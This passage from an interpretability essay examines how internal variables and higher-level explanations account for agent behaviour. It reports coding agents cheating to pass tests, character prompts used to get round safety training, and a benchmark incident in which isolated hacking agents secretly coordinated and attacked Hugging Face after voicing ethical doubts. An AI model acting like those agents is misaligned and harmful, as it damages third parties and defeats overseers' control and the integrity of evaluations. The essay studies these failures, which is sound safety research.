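None of this rules out an internal goal variable, because each model could compute one afresh from the transcript. But a single variable might not be enough to explain an agent's behaviour. In one experiment, several models had to switch from cutting emissions to making a profit. They put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the low-emission shares they already held. A variable set to "profit" would predict the purchases, but something else would have to explain why the models kept their old shares.

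*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) links drift to adversarial pressure, accumulated context, and how well the instruction agrees with the model's values. An account of drift may therefore need to include preferences that come from training and don't change during the run.

These drift studies measured behaviour without examining activations. They describe the drift that a goal variable would have to explain, but nobody has yet shown that such a variable exists in these agents.

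### The Assistant Axis

There is better evidence for a variable that tracks which character a model is playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and recorded its average activations while it answered questions. They then computed a direction at each layer:

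v = mean(default assistant) − mean(other characters)

Lu and colleagues call the direction v the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto it means that the model is close to its usual assistant character.

The experiment measured how far models moved along the axis in conversations of up to 15 turns with users played by other language models. It included 100 conversations for each type of topic. In coding and writing conversations, the projection onto the axis moved slightly but stayed in the normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, it moved well away from the assistant end. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

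Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept the models in their usual character. They moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures, demanded that the model describe its inner experience, or requested a particular literary voice. A regression on the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position.

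If they are right, the position stays low because the user keeps sending the same kind of message. The regression counts against a simple update rule in which each message pushes the model a fixed distance, but it doesn't exclude a slower adjustment over several turns. Messages in one conversation resemble each other, so the latest message may predict the position partly because it is similar to the earlier ones. Predicting the position from both the latest message and the previous position would help to separate these possibilities.

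The axis also helps predict harmful answers. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which Qwen played a character, and followed each with 440 harmful questions, asked separately. Qwen's position on the axis during the opening exchange correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. But the axis leaves out relevant information that is in the text. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues don't report whether the axis improves on a prediction from the text alone.

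To test the axis causally, they limited how far the model could move. If h is the activation vector at some layer and v has length 1, their method, activation capping, replaces h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With the limit τ set to 5, a projection of 2 rises to 5 and a projection of 7 stays at 7. The researchers applied this at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use a character to get round the model's safety training, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. When they replayed a conversation in which Llama had ended up encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts, the capped model recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

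Capping holds the variable in place throughout the conversation, so these results don't show that a change at one turn would carry over to later ones. Researchers could test this by moving the model along the axis at turn 3 only, then checking its position and behaviour at turn 10.

The axis may also explain little of the behaviour in many agent runs. The models stayed in their usual character when coding, and a coding agent can make serious mistakes while in that character. The experiments covered conversations without tools, and none of the three models reasoned before replying.

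### A reading that rises as a coding agent fails

Anthropic has followed internal features through agentic tasks in more recent models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and averaged its activations over each emotion's stories. They then subtracted the average across all emotions and removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

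The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. Their readings changed when the researchers changed only the number in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain, raising the dose from a safe amount to a dangerous one.

In one agentic case, the model repeatedly failed to solve a programming task. According to figure captions reposted by MarketNews, the "desperate" vector became more active as the failures accumulated and the model devised a solution that cheated, then less active once that solution passed the tests.

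By itself, this reading might only reflect the repeated failures visible in the transcript. The researchers therefore steered the model along the vector and measured how often it cheated. The rate ranged from about 5% or less to about 70% depending on the steering, which shows that the vector can drive the behaviour. It doesn't establish how much of the agent's normal cheating results from the normal rise in the vector. To test that, researchers could hold the vector at its starting level throughout the episode, much as capping does for the Assistant Axis, and see how often the agent still cheats.

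Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at the current token and don't by themselves keep track of any character's state across tokens. The model can recover that state by attending to earlier tokens, so an update rule would have to specify what the model retrieves from its earlier activations at each step.

A vector's name can also be a poor guide to its effects. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its published report on the model's testing), reports that steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering towards negative ones reduced them. Generalising from the "desperate" vector would probably have led to the opposite prediction.

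### Which requirements the candidates meet

| Candidate | Readable at every step | Predicts actions beyond the recent text | Changes actions when altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the grid | Yes, but blurry | No, the text predicts better | Not shown |
| Multi-step plan in the grid world | Tested only before the first move | Not shown | Not shown |
| Goal of a trading agent | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested inside the model |
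| Assistant Axis | Yes, at every turn of a conversation | Predicts harmful answers, but not tested against the text | Yes |
| "Desperate" vector | Yes, in the reported episode | Not tested | Yes |

Calling a variable readable assumes that its direction keeps its meaning. This assumption can fail, as it did when the factuality direction reversed during conversations with Gemma. There is some evidence that the Assistant Axis keeps its meaning, because capping still had the expected effect late in the replayed conversations. Researchers could repeat such checks at several points in an agent's run.

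No circuit yet explains how any of these variables changes from one step to the next. The regression on user messages is the closest thing to an update rule, but it describes a correlation, not a computation inside the model. Finding such a circuit should be easier than explaining the whole agent, because researchers would only have to explain one number per step. In the made-up run of 50 steps, they would have to explain 50 numbers instead of 15,000 forward passes. They would still have to check whether the same components raise the "desperate" reading after every failed test.

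## Whether agent behaviour needs explanations above the circuit level

A variable such as the "desperate" reading already describes an agent more coarsely than a circuit does. Some researchers would go further and explain agents by their goals, their circumstances or the other agents around them, with little or no mention of circuits. People use the word "level" in two ways, and distinguishing them helps in judging whether these researchers are right.

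### Two meanings of "level"

Suppose a coding agent tries to install a software package and the connection times out. The agent runs the same command again, and is still repeating it twenty steps later.

David Marr, a neuroscientist, argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels:

- Computational: what problem the system is solving, and why its behaviour makes sense as a solution. The agent needs the package, and a connection that times out often works a minute later.
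- Algorithmic: what the system represents and what procedure it follows. The agent may judge that the error is temporary and therefore retry, or it may just copy the most recent command.
- Implementation: what physically carries out the procedure. In a brain this means neurons. For a language model, researchers usually mean attention heads, MLP neurons and weights, although strictly speaking computer chips do the work.

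Marr's three levels of analysis are three descriptions of the same thing, whereas levels of organisation differ in size. A component is part of a pass, a pass is part of a step, a step is part of a trajectory, and a trajectory may be part of what a group of agents does. Marr's three levels apply at every size.

| | Computational | Algorithmic | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | Predict the next token of the command | Find the last command in the context and copy it | Attention heads and MLP neurons |
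| One trajectory | Install the package despite temporary faults | Retry unless the error looks permanent | Many passes, the text they produce and the server's replies |
| A group of agents | Share one server | Every agent retries at once, with no queue | Many trajectories and the server |

The bottom row can matter a great deal, because hundreds of agents retrying together can keep a server too busy to answer any of them, even though each agent's retries may be sensible on their own. No explanation of a single agent, whether about circuits or goals, would include that effect.

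So an explanation "above the circuit level" may mean a more abstract description of a pass or an account of something larger than a pass. The Dallas circuit is already partly abstract, since "find the state, then its capital" is an algorithm that a very different network could follow. The Sokoban account is also algorithmic, and it covers dozens of moves.

### An argument for leaving circuits out

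The case for higher levels can be put as a short argument:

1. An explanation of a behaviour should identify what made a difference to it.
2. Many agent behaviours would have been the same under many different circuit details.
3. So the explanation of those behaviours should leave the circuit details out and describe the agent at a higher level.

Philosophers of causation call one version of premise 1 proportionality. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It is misleading to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was scarlet, since it would have pecked at a crimson one too, and too general to say that it pecked because the triangle was coloured. "Because it was red" gives just the detail the effect requires.

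The same reasoning applies to the agent. The proportional cause of its retry is an error that looked temporary. "The connection timed out after 30 seconds" is too specific if the agent would also have retried after a 60-second timeout, and "something went wrong" is too general if it would have stopped at "permission denied".

But proportionality can also favour lower levels, because the right amount of detail depends on the question. The exact activations probably don't matter for explaining why the agent retried. However, if it added an option to the command on the fourth attempt in one run but not in another, the proportional cause may well be a small difference in a single pass.

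Generality also needs a limit. Suppose the agent retries after temporary errors and whenever a user has told it to be persistent. "There was a temporary error or a persistent user" covers more cases than either cause alone, but it is a worse explanation of a run in which no user asked for persistence. Premise 1 is reasonable as long as nobody treats it as a general preference for abstract explanations.

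### Many circuits, one behaviour

Premise 2 is a claim of multiple realisation. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made the idea famous in the 1960s and 1970s by arguing that creatures with very different nervous systems could have the same mental state, such as pain. If so, a general theory of pain can't be a theory of one kind of neuron.

For language models, the claim is most convincing when applied to behaviour that several models share. Refusal fell in eight models when researchers gave them tools, and all four models in the first trading simulation drifted from their goals. A description of one model's attention heads could not explain such a general pattern. But explaining why a particular agent kept retrying involves only one set of weights, so it doesn't matter that another model might retry for different reasons.

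Composition depends on whether the circuit varies within a run. If an agent retries twenty times and uses a different circuit each time, the circuit explanation is long while the higher-level one is short. The evidence is mixed. The attention heads that retrieve information from long documents change from token to token, although they come from a fairly stable pool. The Sokoban network uses the same few kernels at every tick, and four separately trained networks had similar kernels.

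Premise 2 can be stated more exactly. Let H be a higher-level state, such as "the agent has just seen an error", C the circuit details and Y the behaviour. The details make no difference if

P(Y | H, C) = P(Y | H)

for every C that is compatible with H. In other words, H has to screen off C, as the context screens off an agent's history. The difficulty is that the equation can hold in every case researchers have looked at and fail in the next one. Here are two agents with invented retry rates.

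| What produces the retry | After a timeout | After "permission denied" |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the last command | 90% | 90% |
| Judging that the error is temporary | 90% | 5% |

An engineer whose logs contain only timeouts would find that the mechanism makes no difference. The engineer might then adopt the simple rule that these agents retry after errors, but the rule fails for one of them once someone changes a file's permissions.

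Jaegwon Kim raised a similar problem for multiple realisation in 1992. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade tested was jadeite, the results give no evidence about nephrite. "Retrying after errors" may likewise be one name for different mechanisms.

Premise 2 therefore needs a stated range of conditions, like the coverage condition for circuits. Within that range the conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it appears, because an explanation can omit circuit details and still refer to the model's internals. The proportional cause of a retry may be the model's estimate of whether the error is temporary, which would be an internal variable like the persistent goals and personas that researchers have looked for.

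### Needed in practice, or in principle

In practice, researchers often need explanations above the circuit level because circuit analysis takes too long or because they can't get access to a model's weights. Better tools could remove the first obstacle, and the model's developer could remove the second by granting access.

The claim that researchers need higher levels in principle means that even someone with a full trace of every operation in the run and unlimited time would need them. Given the server's replies, the trace determines every token the agent wrote, but it doesn't show which operations mattered. To learn that, this person would have to make changes and recompute the run. After enough attempts, they would notice that the agent retries after timeouts of any length but not after permission errors, which is the higher-level explanation.

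So even a perfect observer needs a higher-level description to understand the run, but can work it out from the low-level facts without any further facts about the model. The theory of causal abstraction provides a way to check whether one description faithfully simplifies another. Facts about the server and the other agents have to come from elsewhere, because no trace of the model contains them.

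A more ambitious argument relies on computational irreducibility, an idea of the physicist Stephen Wolfram. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every tick, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour was 1, or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was 1, but not both. A single 1 grows like this:

1 → 111 → 11001 → 1101111 → 110010001

Some cellular automata, which compute each row of cells from the row before, soon produce patterns that look random. Wolfram argues that for many such systems, nobody can work out the millionth row much faster than by computing all the rows before it. If an agent and its environment are irreducible in this sense, no chain of explanations will let us predict the end of a long run with less computation than running it.

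That may be true, though nobody has proved it for agents. But like Turing's result about machines that may never stop, it limits every kind of explanation, so it doesn't favour higher-level explanations over lower-level ones. Rule 30 has a complete mechanistic explanation that fits in one sentence. Even if predicting a cell's value takes a lot of computation, it may still be possible to explain afterwards why that cell was 1.

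Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some irreducible cellular automata become predictable at a coarser level, when researchers group the cells into blocks and keep only part of the information about each block. Similarly, it may be easy to predict that an agent will still be retrying at step 50, even if its exact words are unpredictable. Researchers have to find such groupings by experiment, since irreducibility doesn't guarantee that useful ones exist.

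### The complex-systems critique

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that language models are complex systems and that researchers should study them as such. Meteorologists and psychologists begin with large-scale patterns and work down if they need to. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

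Their most interesting argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind has to fit in roughly a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave out many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model. It doesn't apply in the same way to one behaviour, because an explanation of why an agent keeps retrying a command doesn't have to include the model's knowledge of French history. The point about unusual cases counts against every short explanation. "It retries unless the error looks permanent" leaves out more than a circuit does, so anyone worried about rare failures has even more reason to worry about higher-level accounts.

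The comparison with weather also assumes that small details average out. Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because the effects of many molecules combine into stable quantities such as pressure and temperature. Nobody has shown that an agent's forward passes combine like this. One randomly drawn token can decide whether an agent archives or deletes a folder, and in the experiments with hints, small biases at many points seem to have added up to a different answer.

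Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which months of work identified components for one task, but those components explained less once the task's format changed slightly. Later researchers found similar results when they moved circuits between variants of a task. But the article's list of disappointments doesn't include attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier.

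As an alternative, the article proposes representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, such as the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis. This approach is above the level of circuits but still uses the model's internals, so the critique gives little support for explaining agents from their behaviour alone.

### Behaviour first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) make a more thorough case for starting with behaviour. They mainly criticise research that looks inside language models for beliefs, desires and intentions.

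Friedman and Duede take belief as an example. A probe may find a direction that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. But people also act on things they merely accept, as a lawyer may proceed on the assumption that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across situations, whereas what people accept varies with what is at stake. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe the effects. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to do this.

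Friedman and Duede make a similar point about the rhyming experiments with Claude. When the model planned its line, features for a second possible rhyme remained active and influenced what it wrote. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this sort of influence as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan in the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan and let it shape how they carry out their first one. An experiment on one line of verse can't settle which description is better.

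Their alternative is to study behaviour while varying the model's situation, including:

- its training or system instructions
- the prompt
- the tools it can use
- what has accumulated in its context.

They want the tests to be severe, meaning that a model without the property in question would almost certainly fail them. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues had models read about a subject or argue over it, and found, without needing to look inside the models, that their stated opinions and choices of tool both shifted.

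Much of the argument comes from Krakauer and colleagues, who warned in 2017 that neuroscientists were studying circuits without paying enough attention to behaviour. One of their examples is the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had mapped the fish's responses using signals that covered its whole body. Then they watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produces signals in one small area, while whole-body signals mostly resemble communication from other fish. When they tried small-area signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism the earlier experiments had missed.

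Similarly, researchers found the refusal direction using chat prompts, but they could tell little from those prompts about how much less often models would refuse once they had tools. They had to test the models with tools to find out.

Friedman and Duede expect mechanistic work to produce important results, but not to provide "the whole or even the largest part of the story". They accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and regard this limit as a virtue because it stops researchers from claiming more than they have tested.

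For agents, the limit is a serious one, because people most want predictions about the situations that nobody has tested.

### Knowing when an account will break

Defenders of mechanistic explanation reply that you can't tell from a behavioural rule where it stops working. In the invented example, both agents retry after 90% of timeouts, but predicting what each will do after a permission error requires knowing how it decides.

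The Sokoban network is the best real example. Researchers could find the board size at which it began to fail by testing its behaviour. But they had to study its weights to learn why it failed and which weights to change to extend the range of board sizes it could handle.

A mechanism gives this kind of warning only if the account of it covers the new conditions. The account of refusal in chat didn't cover tool use, and only behavioural tests showed how much models would differ there. The Sokoban researchers also knew where to look for a mechanism because they had already seen the network fail.

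This is why some neuroscientists and philosophers prefer explanations that span several levels. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver discusses how animals navigate. The animal learns a maze, its hippocampus forms a map, connections between neurons in the hippocampus grow stronger, and molecules on those neurons open and close. Craver counts a part as belonging to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and having the animal perform the behaviour changes the part.

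To study the retrying agent, researchers could vary the error message, the tools and the context to find out when it gives up. They could then look for a feature that tracks whether an error seems temporary, and check that changing the message changes the feature and that changing the feature changes the retry rate. Finally, they could use the feature to predict the agent's behaviour in an untested case, such as a permanent error with a reassuring message. The "desperate" vector passes a rough version of the two-way test, since its reading rose as failures accumulated and steering it changed how often the model cheated. The chain-of-attribution proposal also combines behavioural experiments with circuit analysis.

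The last step justifies the combination. If the feature predicts nothing beyond what the behavioural experiments have already established, researchers would lose nothing by leaving it out.

### A test case: the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why.

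The explanation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) goes roughly as follows:

1. Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30% to 40% can't be solved in the way the instructions require.
2. The agents worked out how to obtain the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers.
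3. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked, and many hoped to find out from data held by Hugging Face.
4. By then they had found one another and were sharing discoveries and dividing up the work.

The belief in step 2 was false. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the agents could have submitted what they had and received full marks.

In Marr's terms, this explanation is mainly computational, since it describes the problem the agents were trying to solve and why their actions seemed helpful to them. The description of how they assigned work and vetoed each other's plans is algorithmic. The explanation covers whole trajectories and the group, and it doesn't rely on any circuits.

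An explanation of the agents' behaviour has to include the group. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, most of them quickly. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others. Someone who assumed that each agent was only trying to raise its own score would have predicted that none would volunteer.

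### What the evidence can support

METR relied on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that it made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing.

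For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the analysis listed every motive found in each agent's transcript. It classified 97 as motivated by getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 by getting solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 by helping other agents. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

Even if the classifications are right, they don't establish that the motives made a difference. Nearly every agent in contact with the group joined, and the count leaves out those that didn't, which may have been just as curious about the scorer. The classifications also rely on what the agents wrote. Resampling experiments on other models have shown that a stated reason can have almost no effect, and that an influence the model never mentions can change its answer. The investigators couldn't run such experiments on the model behind about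 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Better evidence of difference-making comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This fits step 1 well, but it isn't conclusive. Agents with unsolvable tasks presumably kept working for longer, which gave them more time to discover other agents. To separate the effect of unsolvability from the effect of extra time, researchers would have to give agents solvable tasks that take just as long.

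Despite these weaknesses, a circuit explanation probably couldn't have replaced this one. Attribution graphs for a few thousand tokens might have shown how an agent came to write a particular message, but not that the scorer's supposed check didn't exist or that hundreds of other agents had the same problem.

### What the investigation left unexplained

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. They usually went ahead. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

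Yet the agents did stop short of other actions. One agent asked the others for consent to send a researcher a polite email requesting access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Neither ignoring ethical concerns whenever they wanted information about the scorer nor consistently respecting such concerns explains why the agents held back the email but didn't leave Hugging Face alone. METR reports both facts but doesn't explain the difference.

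Models with tools can internally represent a request as harmful and still need a stronger signal before they refuse. Researchers could measure a similar signal at the two decisions, which might help explain why they differed. If the email produced a much stronger signal, one threshold might explain both decisions. If the signals were equal, something else must have made the difference, perhaps that so many other agents had already joined the attack.

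*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into system-related factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as malicious instructions on a web page; and cognitive factors, such as a misunderstood request. METR covered the impossible tasks and the mistaken belief about the scorer, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which leaves another gap in the explanation.

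OpenAI's partial answer is that it trains some agents to work together, and it believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. Through monitoring, it found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This is consistent with the explanation, but many habits can grow over the same period. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the cooperative tasks and see whether it still looks for other agents.

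These gaps matter for preventing another attack. If METR is right about the motive, telling the agents how OpenAI actually scored them would have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. They would also have learned that their cheating had already worked. The investigation couldn't test whether the same agents would have gone just as far on another task with no scorer to worry about, which depends on the model as well as its circumstances.
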